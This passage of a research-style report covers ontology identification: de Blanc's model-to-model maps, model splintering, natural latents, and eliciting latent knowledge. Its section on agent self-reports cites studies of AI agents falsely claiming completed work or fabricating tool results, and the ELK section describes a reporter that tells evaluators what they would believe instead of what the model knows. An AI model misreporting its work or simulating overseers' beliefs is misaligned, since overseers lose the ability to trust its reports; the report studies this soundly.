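| Have the agent ask its programmers | The agent also has to find its programmers in the new model |

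Arbital treats most of these as research directions, possibly to be combined. It also predicts that the problem will arise well before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first.

Even a successful rebinding involves decisions that the old goal didn't settle. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts as carbon depends on whether "carbon" means "six protons" or "six protons and six neutrons", and nobody had to choose before they knew about neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still have to decide how much to care about it.

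### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc had already proposed a method for small models in 2011. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, and the old and new models share the same actions and sensor readings. When the agent takes an action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. A second matrix, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

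The method looks for a map φ that takes each new state to an old one, or to a probability distribution over old ones. The value of a new state *s* is then *U*(φ(*s*)), averaged if φ is uncertain:

*U*₁(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*₀(*t*)

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ even though it need not be an exact inverse. If both maps are good, one can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same procedure works starting from the old model.

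He measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), which is zero when the distribution *Q* matches *P* and grows as *Q* becomes a worse approximation. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The maps should minimise the sum of four terms:

- Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) is the error when the old model predicts what actions do in the new one.
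- *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) is the error when the old model predicts the new model's sensor readings.
- Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) is the error when the new model predicts what actions do in the old one.
- *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹) is the error when the new model predicts the old model's sensor readings.

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in both sensor terms that makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The terms above follow his explanation in words.)

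His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four squares have values 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random numbers and keeping changes that reduce the total error. The search found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

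| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right-hand end corresponds to the old one, so it gets a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. However, the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time. This doesn't matter here because the goal doesn't distinguish between the middle squares. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, although someone who wanted the second square might not want the third one at all.

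The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can see whether it has reached its goal, so the sensor readings alone are enough to determine the new values. The error in predicting the new sensor readings is zero only if the new right end maps entirely to the old right end and no other square maps there. Any φ that does this gives the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, however it maps the other squares.

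### Two states that behave alike

As a harder test of the method, suppose the old model has two states: a sealed parcel of long-acting metformin, worth 1, and a sealed parcel of short-acting metformin, worth 0. The agent can wait or look up the order. Neither action changes what is in the parcel, and the order is marked "delivered" in both states. The new model also has two states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that behave the same way.

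All four error terms are zero whether *s*₁ is matched with the long-acting tablets or the short-acting ones, but matching it with the short-acting tablets makes the agent value exactly the wrong parcel. The search's result would depend on its random starting numbers, and more runs wouldn't help because both matches have zero error.

The same thing happens whenever the old model has a symmetry. Let σ be an operation that swaps some of the old states without changing any of the matrices *T*₀ˣ or *A*₀. Replacing φ with σφ, and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹σ⁻¹, leaves the total error unchanged, but the value of a new state changes from *U*(φ(*s*)) to *U*(σφ(*s*)). The method can therefore carry the goal over reliably only if the swapped states were equally valuable.

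A better measure of error would not fix this. De Blanc's first requirement is that φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. But in this example, only the label "long-acting" connects one of the states to the right tablets. Any method that ignores labels has to choose arbitrarily or give both parcels the same value.

If the agent could also ask the patient to open the parcel and read out the label, the two states would lead to different readings and the structure would determine φ. So a translation built from structure alone can carry over a value if the difference people care about would affect something the agent could observe. For values that depend on things nobody observes, the translation also needs information from outside both models, such as a labelled example or a person's answer to a question.

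A finer model can cause trouble even without a symmetry. If the old model had a single state for "has metformin", worth 1, φ would have to map both kinds of tablet to it. Both would then be worth 1, even though the patient who feels sick on the short-acting form would value that one less.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests instead treating two representations of a goal as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour. Some transformations change the rewards for individual steps without changing which behaviour is best. Similarly, a simplified world model can be inaccurate and still lead to good plans, as when someone drives to a new address in a familiar town without thinking about every street. Unlike de Blanc's method, this standard ignores differences that don't matter to the goal. But it isn't enough to choose φ, because the agent can't know which behaviour is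 best in the new model without already having the goal in that model.

### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

A more recent system takes an approach similar to de Blanc's. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Different models produce incompatible lists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a translator between models' embeddings that was trained without any text embedded by both models. As with φ and φ⁻¹, translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return roughly the original. Translations should also look like the other model's real embeddings and preserve the similarities between texts.

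To test the method, which relies on structure alone, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings and looked for each one's closest match among 8,192 candidates. On text like that used in training, the closest match was correct 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

Patient records were much harder to match for most pairs of models. For translations from the model GTR to the model E5, the match rate fell from 84% to 1%, but the average similarity between a translation and its correct target fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The records probably resemble one another so closely that a translation can be close to the correct record and still be closer to another patient's. A translation that is only close to its target may not be enough to tell apart two kinds of metformin.

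### Using a person's ontology to plan

De Blanc's agent translates its own goal from one of its models to another. One can set up the same problem for a person's goal by describing both her ontology and the AI's as partially observable Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states, starting probabilities, a rule for how actions change the state and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. Her utility function, *U*, assigns a value to whole histories of states in her ontology. After inferring her ontology and *U* from her behaviour, the AI could use them in three ways:

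1. It could imitate her.
2. It could look for the plan with the highest *U*, using her ontology to predict the results.
3. It could use its own ontology to predict the results, and score them with *U*(φ(*h*)), where φ translates a history *h* into her ontology.

Imitation makes little use of the AI's abilities. Planning in a person's ontology lets the AI search through more plans than she could, but it leaves out anything the AI knows and she doesn't. If she thinks all metformin tablets are the same, the AI would plan as if they were.

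Using the AI's own predictions avoids this but makes everything depend on φ. The AI searches for the history with the highest translated value, so even a rare error in φ can matter a lot. If φ mistranslates one history in a million, an AI looking for the highest score might choose exactly that one, even though random sampling would almost never find it.

φ must also handle abstract concepts. A history in which the AI manipulates the patient should translate into one where she has little autonomy, but the AI may have no variable for autonomy if it doesn't need one for prediction. The matrix Ψ in Lang and Forré's framework has a similar job, and it likewise works only if the AI's features contain enough information to recover the person's.

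### When old features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses "model splintering" for cases where concepts that worked in one model of the world break down in another. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes an AI that learns from pictures of people, with "happy" written on the pictures of smiling people and "sad" on the others. The AI gets a reward for the happy pictures. Once it can change the text, it produces pictures of unsmiling people labelled "happy". In its old model, the expression and the text always went together, so it had no need to distinguish them.

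Let *q* be a map that takes situations in the new model back to the old ones they correspond to. A new reward function *R*\* agrees with the old one, *R*, if *R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) for every new situation *e* that has an old counterpart. In Armstrong's example, many functions pass this test:

*R*\* = α · (smiling) + (1 − α) · (labelled "happy")

Every value of α gives the right rewards for the original pictures. But a picture of an unsmiling person labelled "happy" scores 1 − α, which can be anything from 0 to 1. De Blanc's φ has to assign such a picture to some mixture of old states. In the splintering approach, the picture has no old counterpart, so the old reward doesn't determine its value.

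The ambiguity is much like the one in the pharmacy manager's ratings, but here the agent may be able to detect it. It can find several simple reward functions that fit the old cases and check whether they disagree about a new case. If they do, it can act cautiously or ask. The functions have to be simple because one can always invent a rule that makes an exception for a single picture. Simplicity depends partly on which features the agent uses, so this method doesn't give a unique answer.

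When a new model distinguishes things that the old one treated as the same, the goal doesn't always need to distinguish them too. For example, the ideal gas law treats a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen alike, whereas the more accurate van der Waals equation distinguishes between them. Someone filling a balloon might not care which gas it is, but a patient who needs oxygen would.

Splintering is also easy to miss when a model changes in stages. Suppose the agent at first reads only the text and works for a while with new pictures, some of which have the wrong text. When it later learns to recognise faces, it will seem clear that its goal is about the text. The original pictures fit both a goal about text and a goal about faces, so the agent should compare its new model with those pictures rather than with its latest version of the goal.

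Armstrong's proposed remedy is concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one, and argues that AI alignment requires it. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests using people's preferences about how to extend their values, such as a preference for consistency or simplicity. If these still allow several extensions, the AI should use a conservative mix of them. This seems sensible for a parcel left with a neighbour, where a cautious agent could phone the patient. It is less clear what a conservative mix would be when every option is bad under at least one extension.

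### Several problems under one name

These examples may not all need the same solution. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, divides ontology identification into problems of differing difficulty. Some involve a change in the level of detail:

- The easiest have a bridge law, a rule that connects a term in one theory to a term in another. Physics connects heat to the motion of molecules in this way.
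- In harder cases, one higher-level state can have many different physical forms. Two people can both be in pain with different patterns of brain activity, so no single brain pattern will do as a definition.
- The hardest involve theories whose concepts don't correspond at all. Mass in Newton's physics and mass in Einstein's share a name, but Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in holding that there is no logical relation between them. More data wouldn't be enough, because the agent would have to understand both theories.

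Other cases involve a change of context. An agent that drives people to work might learn astrophysics and conclude that one journey makes no difference to the universe. It should ignore this wider context. But a language program that has only seen letters should take punctuation into account once it discovers it, because punctuation changes what sentences mean. Pärnpuu suggests running simulations to see whether the new context helps the agent achieve its original goal. Social concepts instead require evidence about people. The meaning of "person", for example, has changed over time, and the evidence for what it means in a given society is how people there speak and behave.

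The division is useful, but the difficulty also depends on what the goal is about. A pharmacy agent could replace Newton's physics with Einstein's and still know which bottle holds the metformin. An apparently minor change, such as learning that couriers sometimes leave parcels with neighbours, might cause it far more trouble.

Pärnpuu also reproduces Armstrong's list of what an ontological crisis might do to an agent's utility function. A completely scrambled goal that the agent can't influence is one of the less dangerous outcomes. Armstrong gives the highest danger rating to a goal with a lot of noise added, because the change would be difficult to detect.

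### Relying on concepts the agent has learned

One reply is that nobody needs to build φ by hand. A commenter on Arbital's page argued that an agent could relearn what a "programmer" is under the new physics the same way it first learned it, or, more likely, that its beliefs about programmers and physics would adjust together. In the commenter's view, the difficulty comes mostly from the diamond example, which tempts people to write the goal directly into a model of the world. The commenter considered that approach a dead end anyway, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently made a similar objection.

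This reply is more persuasive now because language models learn the word "diamond" from a great deal of text, much of which already connects gemstones, carbon atoms and nuclei. Pärnpuu also accepts that learned systems might solve the problem without an explicit map, since human brains apparently do.

Researchers still disagree about how far different models learn the same concepts. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores for model size and found that models still agree on which items are close neighbours, but it found little evidence that their overall geometry converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours to which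 items are connected, but much less to the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) then argued that correcting for model size can itself remove signs of overall convergence.

Models can also be similar for reasons other than having learned about the same world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' shared architecture.

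Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and 21 language models ground abstract concepts, for instance in sensorimotor or social terms. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.38 on average, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 0.97 between people. The models' answers were much closer to one another. The gap between models and people may matter less than it seems, since a model could describe consent in unusual terms and still recognise it reliably. But it is a reason to test abstract concepts separately rather than assume they transfer as well as "diamond" does.

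Even if the agent has the right concept, its goal still has to refer to that concept, which is the pointers problem again. The commenter on Arbital's page accepted that getting agents to care about things in the real world was a problem. Relearning doesn't solve this problem if the old examples fit several concepts, as Armstrong's pictures did.

Sometimes people have no settled concept for the agent to learn. With the parcel left at a neighbour's, for example, the agent would have to ask the patient whether it counts as received.

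## When two models are guaranteed to share a concept

Evidence that different models converge on the same concepts is mixed, and even a strong average similarity wouldn't ensure that an agent's next model contains the particular concept its goal refers to. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that the next model must contain the concept if a certain condition holds. They consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with entirely different latent variables. In a toy case from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. Alice's latent variable is the die's bias, and she wants to know whether it can be computed from whatever Bob's network uses instead.

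### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob must first agree on a way to split what they observe into parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. These could be two regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. A latent variable Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent given its value:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows Λ then learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Λ is redundant if either part alone determines it, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions.

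Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas that has settled to a steady temperature in a closed container. Measuring any one region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, as long as the region contains enough molecules. Molecular motion is chaotic, so two regions that aren't too close together have almost nothing else in common. Other descriptions of the gas fail one condition or the other:

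| Candidate latent | Mediates between regions? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Very nearly | Very nearly |
| Whether the gas is above 20 °C | No, because one region still reveals how hot or cold the other is | Very nearly |
| The position and speed of every molecule | Yes | No, because one region doesn't reveal the molecules in another |

### Why natural latents translate

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each one's latent mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent *A* is a function of Bob's latent *B*, whichever *B* he uses, if and only if *A* is natural.

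To see why naturalness is enough, we can fix a value of *B*. The two parts are then independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But both equal *A*, so they always match. Two independent variables can always match only if neither varies. So *A* has a single value for each value of *B*, which means *B* determines *A*.

For the other direction, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once he knows *X*₁, *X*₂ adds no information about it. For Alice's guarantee to cover this choice, *A* must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *A* must be a function of *X*₂ too, which makes *A* redundant.

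The assumption that *A* mediates also matters. Without it, Alice could choose a constant, which anyone can compute from anything but which explains nothing.

In the pharmacy example, the patient is Alice and the agent is Bob. If her concept is natural, the agent's model determines it, no matter how much more detail the model contains. Otherwise, the theorem implies only that some possible agent lacks the concept, and the agent she actually deals with might still have it.

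### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

Real latents are rarely exactly redundant, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It measures errors with conditional entropy, *H*(*A* | *X*₁), the uncertainty about *A* that remains on average after someone sees *X*₁. This is zero if *X*₁ settles the matter and one bit if *A* is still like the toss of a fair coin. The bound is:

*H*(*A* | *B*) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂

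Here ε₀ measures how far the parts are from being independent given *B*, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainties about *A* given *X*₁ and given *X*₂.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. If the larger redundancy error is counted twice, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting each error once lowers this to 0.058 bits, because the other error is zero.

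Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. Using a normal approximation, Carol gets different medians from the two batches about 1.8% of the time, and knowing the bias still leaves about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the median. So the tighter bound is fairly close to the true value.

The median isn't a natural latent, though. Knowing that heads came up more often leaves a lot unknown about the bias, so Carol can still learn about each batch from the other. The calculation illustrates the central step of the proof, which is that any mediator must contain whatever is redundant.

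*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that low conditional entropy may not imply other senses of "approximately determined". But it does limit wrong guesses. If someone always guesses the most likely value, their probability of being wrong is at most half the conditional entropy in bits, so a conditional entropy of 0.12 bits means at most 6% wrong guesses.

But this is an average, so it could hide the cases people care about most. If one parcel in a thousand goes missing, the total uncertainty about delivery is only 0.011 bits. A "translation" that always outputs "delivered" has an error no larger than that, but it misses every lost parcel.

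### The courier's log, the receipt and the pill count

Suppose we can check whether the patient's parcel was delivered using the courier's log, a signed receipt, or a count of her tablets a day later. Any one of these is normally enough to tell, so delivery looks roughly redundant across the three.

Mediation is harder to get. If the log and the receipt both come from the same screen on the driver's device, a driver who completes that screen early makes both wrong. Someone who already knew that the parcel hadn't arrived could then still use the log to predict the receipt. So the concept that mediates between these two sources is "the driver completed the screen", not "the parcel was delivered". That concept is also redundant, so the theorem would guarantee that the agent shares it, but the patient doesn't care about it.

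A better choice is two sources that go wrong for unrelated reasons, such as the log and the pill count. Suppose couriers deliver 90% of parcels and each source is independently wrong 2% of the time. Each source leaves about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about delivery, for a total of about 0.19 bits. So if the agent's latent mediates between the log and the count, a guess about delivery based on that latent is wrong for at most about 9% of orders. This guarantee is barely useful, since always guessing "delivered" would be wrong for only 10%. If each source were wrong 0.1% of the time, the limit would be just under 1%. A particular agent may do much better than these limits, because they cover every latent it could have.

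"The patient feels cared for" is different because it might show up in the pharmacy's data only in what she tells the pharmacist on the phone. A latent that only one source reveals isn't redundant, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Adding another source, such as what she tells her sister, could perhaps provide a guarantee, but only if each source alone reveals how she feels. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the sealed parcels of long-acting and short-acting metformin, on which de Blanc's method failed, because nothing the agent could observe depended on which tablets were inside.

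Some concepts are visible only when someone combines the parts, and a reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) asked how the theory handles them. For example, a prescription for ibuprofen and one for a blood-pressure drug each look harmless alone, so "these two drugs are dangerous together" isn't redundant across the prescriptions. It could be redundant across the doctor's complete list and the pharmacy's complete list, since each contains both drugs. Whether a concept is natural therefore depends on how people divide the evidence, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division.

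### How much noise a shared concept can survive

An exact natural latent is possible only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given some fact that can be determined from either one alone. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this condition to two measures from information theory. Gács and Körner's measure (1973) is the amount of information that two observers can each extract from their own data and be certain that their results match. Wyner's measure (1975) is the smallest amount of information that fully explains the correlation between the two sets of data. Mutual information, the usual measure of how much two variables reveal about each other, is at least as large as the first measure and no larger than the second. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

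They rarely are. If Alice and Bob see the same fair coin toss, all three equal one bit. If there is a 1% chance that a separate coin toss replaces what Bob sees, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the amount they can extract with certainty falls to zero because Alice can never be completely sure what Bob saw.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out how close a noisy pair can get. It uses a weaker form of redundancy, which I call *r*₁ and *r*₂.

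 Here *r*₁ is what *X*₁ would still reveal about Λ to someone who had already seen *X*₂, and *r*₂ is the reverse. With *m* for the mediation error and *I* for mutual information, any latent satisfies:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ = *I*(Λ; *X*₁, *X*₂) − *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂) + *m*

So anything one observer can't read off alone is either information in the concept beyond what the parts share, or agreement between the parts that the concept doesn't explain. For two measurements with normally distributed noise, a concept that explains all the agreement must include up to half a bit of information that can't be read from either measurement alone. The amount approaches this limit as the measurements become more alike, but is zero when they are identical. Letting the concept leave some agreement unexplained reduces the unreadable information, but for very similar measurements the best balance still leaves about a fifth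 of a bit of each.

The bias of a coin or die behaves the same way. Wentworth and Lorell list it as an approximate natural latent, but a second run as long as the first adds about half a bit of information about it, however long the runs are. With Carol's coin, though, one batch of 1,000 flips already provides about 4.4 bits about the bias, and few decisions would depend on the half bit that a second batch would add.

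Suppose the temperature affects both whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goosebumps. An observer who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the temperature exactly. Temperature is then natural in the weaker, "stochastic" sense. The theorem requires a "deterministic" latent, which each part nearly determines by itself, such as whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog. It took more than a year to settle whether a stochastic latent guarantees that a deterministic one exists.

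*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) offered a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one, with errors at most a fixed multiple as large. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe finding a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of work. They still believed the result, because the largest ratio they could find between the errors of the two kinds of latent was about 1.82.

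In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof that he had developed with language models and that a computer has checked. It limited the deterministic latent's total error to 1,771 times the stochastic latent's, and contributors soon reduced that multiple to 96. This is still too large for much practical use. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits would guarantee a deterministic one with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, which is only slightly better than the 1 bit that a constant latent guarantees for two yes-or-no observations.

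### Reasoners who nearly agree

The theorem still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail with small errors in the agreement between Alice and Bob. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰.

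Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million bits. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty. Both latents are natural to within roughly a billionth of a bit, so a small divergence between two models does not guarantee that their latents are similar.

Some readers replied that concepts ought to behave this way, because Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the channel, and even a short scientific paper can change how a whole field divides up its subject. Another reader suggested that a realistic reasoner would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and weigh the hypotheses against each other. The post describes one way to construct latents that do carry over between similar distributions, by redrawing each part at random given the others, but the error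 bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

This limitation matters for AI because an agent is most useful when it predicts better than the people it works for. The patient and the agent need to agree only about the observations in question, so they could disagree about chemistry and still share the concept "delivered". But if the agent knows, but the patient doesn't, that one driver completes his screens early, they no longer agree about the log and the pill count, and the theorem doesn't apply.

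### Are human concepts natural?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is broader than the theorem. It holds that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same summaries. The theorem doesn't establish that the concepts people value are natural.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. This is good evidence that minds often converge, but it doesn't show that they do so because the concepts mediate and are redundant. Today's models learn largely from things people wrote or photographed, which could explain much of the convergence without the theorem. In that case, a language model might understand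 "delivered" while a system trained only on sensor readings might not.

Critics also suspect that many concepts can't be separated from the people who use them. "Behind" depends on a point of view, and "contaminated" depends on someone who minds what is in the tablets. One possible reply is that people are part of the world too. If several patients would all refuse the same dropped tablets, their reactions could reveal a shared standard, which might be natural across the patients even though it isn't natural across the tablets. This seems plausible for contamination but less so for feeling cared for, because patients may have quite different standards for that.

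Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the approach to many latents. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the shared aim as getting from agreement on a few observations to agreement on many abstract concepts. In condensation, each latent belongs to the set of observations it helps to explain. "The parcel was delivered" could belong to the log, the receipt and the pill count, and "the driver completed the screen" to only the log and the receipt. Several latents describe the pharmacy better than one can. But the exact guarantee requires that each latent can be recovered from every observation it belongs to, and a log with false entries doesn't show whether the parcel arrived.

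Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when a translation exists, reasoners who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents. There may be many candidates. Robert Adragna, who has been studying whether language models meet the hypothesis's assumptions, notes that any group of dogs within a larger collection may have its own shared features, and so its own natural latent. A collection of 30 dogs has over a billion such groups.

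Engineers can already train systems to separate shared information from the rest. De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, built an image codec with one channel for information shared by several vision tasks and others for information specific to each task. But such a shared channel isn't labeled, so engineers would still need something like the pharmacy manager's audited order to tell whether it carried "the parcel was delivered" or "the driver completed the screen".

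## Asking the agent what its actions did

People can also find out what an agent's model contains by asking the agent. A manager who sees the status "delivered" could ask whether the patient has her tablets. If the agent answers honestly, nobody has to work out what each part of its model represents. Most agents already report what they did at the end of a task, so people are used to relying on such answers.

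### Reports that a log can check

Some of these reports are false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had described, and the agent had misreported its own actions in 10.3% of them. One user found that an agent had reported changing all 15 files but had left one unchanged. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. Both figures are shares of known failures, so neither measures how often an agent's report is false.

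*MCAIR* (2026) defines the main failure by comparing two yes-or-no judgements about a task *x*. The first, *e*, is 1 if the agent's recorded steps τ show that it completed the task. The second, *r*, is 1 if its final report *R* gives the impression that it did. The agent is unfaithful when

*e*(*x*, τ) < *r*(*x*, *R*)

An agent that fails and admits it is faithful under this definition.

Many false reports may be fairly simple to prevent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a tool's failure honestly when their input states it, and mostly invent results when they have to infer it. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut dishonest answers by an order of magnitude.

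But suppose the courier's system wrongly reports a handover. The agent's steps then support its report that the order is complete, so *e* and *r* are both 1, but the patient still has no tablets. If the agent has also seen from the van's location that the courier never reached her street, it has information the manager lacks. The manager can't discover this by comparing the agent's report with its log of completed steps, so he needs the agent to volunteer it or answer honestly when he asks.

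### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named the problem of getting such answers and illustrated it with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many locks and other devices. It relies on a predictor, a model that uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate samples of predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the best predicted rating.

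Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it, and people would rate the footage highly. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report what it knows in cases like this. The knowledge is "latent" because it is hidden from the people who ask.

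The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. Two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The **direct translator** computes its answer from the predictor's internal state *z*, as *f*(*z*). It reports what the model believes.
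- The **human simulator** takes only the predicted footage *v* and the actions *a*, and works out what a human evaluator would conclude from them, *h*(*v*, *a*).

In Lang and Forré's notation, the first reports the true features λ, to the extent that the model represents them accurately, and the second reports the believed features ε.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
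|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph of the diamond over the lens | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief alters the camera's signal without leaving a trace | No | No | Yes | No |
| A fault makes the camera show an empty vault | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The two reporters agree in the first three cases, which are the only ones people can label with confidence. Both reporters therefore have the same training error, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Any mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator.

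### Better labels and better simulators

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case, however the AI reasoned. One of them would propose a method, and another would try to describe a plausible situation in which the method produced a dishonest reporter.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other evaluators, and then label the cases herself. She knows what she did, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will get some of her cases wrong. A pharmacy could do the same by asking a courier to stage false deliveries. But the reporter could learn to simulate a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would then get all her cases right and still miss a trick that relies on physics no one knows.

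AI assistants could teach people more physics. But explaining some knowledge to people may take far more resources than training a network to acquire it, so the assistants might never catch up with a reasonable amount of resources. In the most speculative proposal, people would adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions. This model might contain nothing that they recognise as a diamond, which would leave them unable to label the cases.

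These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues thought the first approach, training on easy questions, might well produce honest answers in practice. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Having the concept and reporting it

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK, in which the AI reasons with a network of variables and the main difficulty is matching those variables to a person's. In the wider sense used so far in this report, solving ontology identification means finding which function of the agent's variables, if any, corresponds to "the patient has her medicine". Solving ELK means finding a training method that gets the agent to answer questions using that function.

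An agent could share all of the patient's concepts and still tell her what she would believe anyway, so ELK could fail even if their ontologies matched. Conversely, developers might find the right function and use it to score the agent's plans without the agent ever answering a question.

The problems are connected through *f*, which can answer honestly only if the agent's model contains something that the question refers to. This need not be a single variable. If the vault's predictor records what is at each point in space, *f* can search the points for the diamond. But in Demski's example of depression, there may be no suitable function. Neither "yes" nor "no" would then be honest, and the best the agent could do is explain that the question doesn't fit its model. The natural latents theorem can guarantee that a suitable function exists, but not that training will select it over the human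 simulator.

Christiano and colleagues set most of these awkward cases aside. Their narrow version of ELK covers only plain questions about the world where the agent's answer is clearly wrong and the agent clearly knows better. One sign that an agent knows better is that it correctly predicts an event's visible effects while denying that the event happened. An agent that has seen only a sealed parcel doesn't know which kind of metformin is inside, so no solution to ELK would help the patient in that case.

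### The weather reporter

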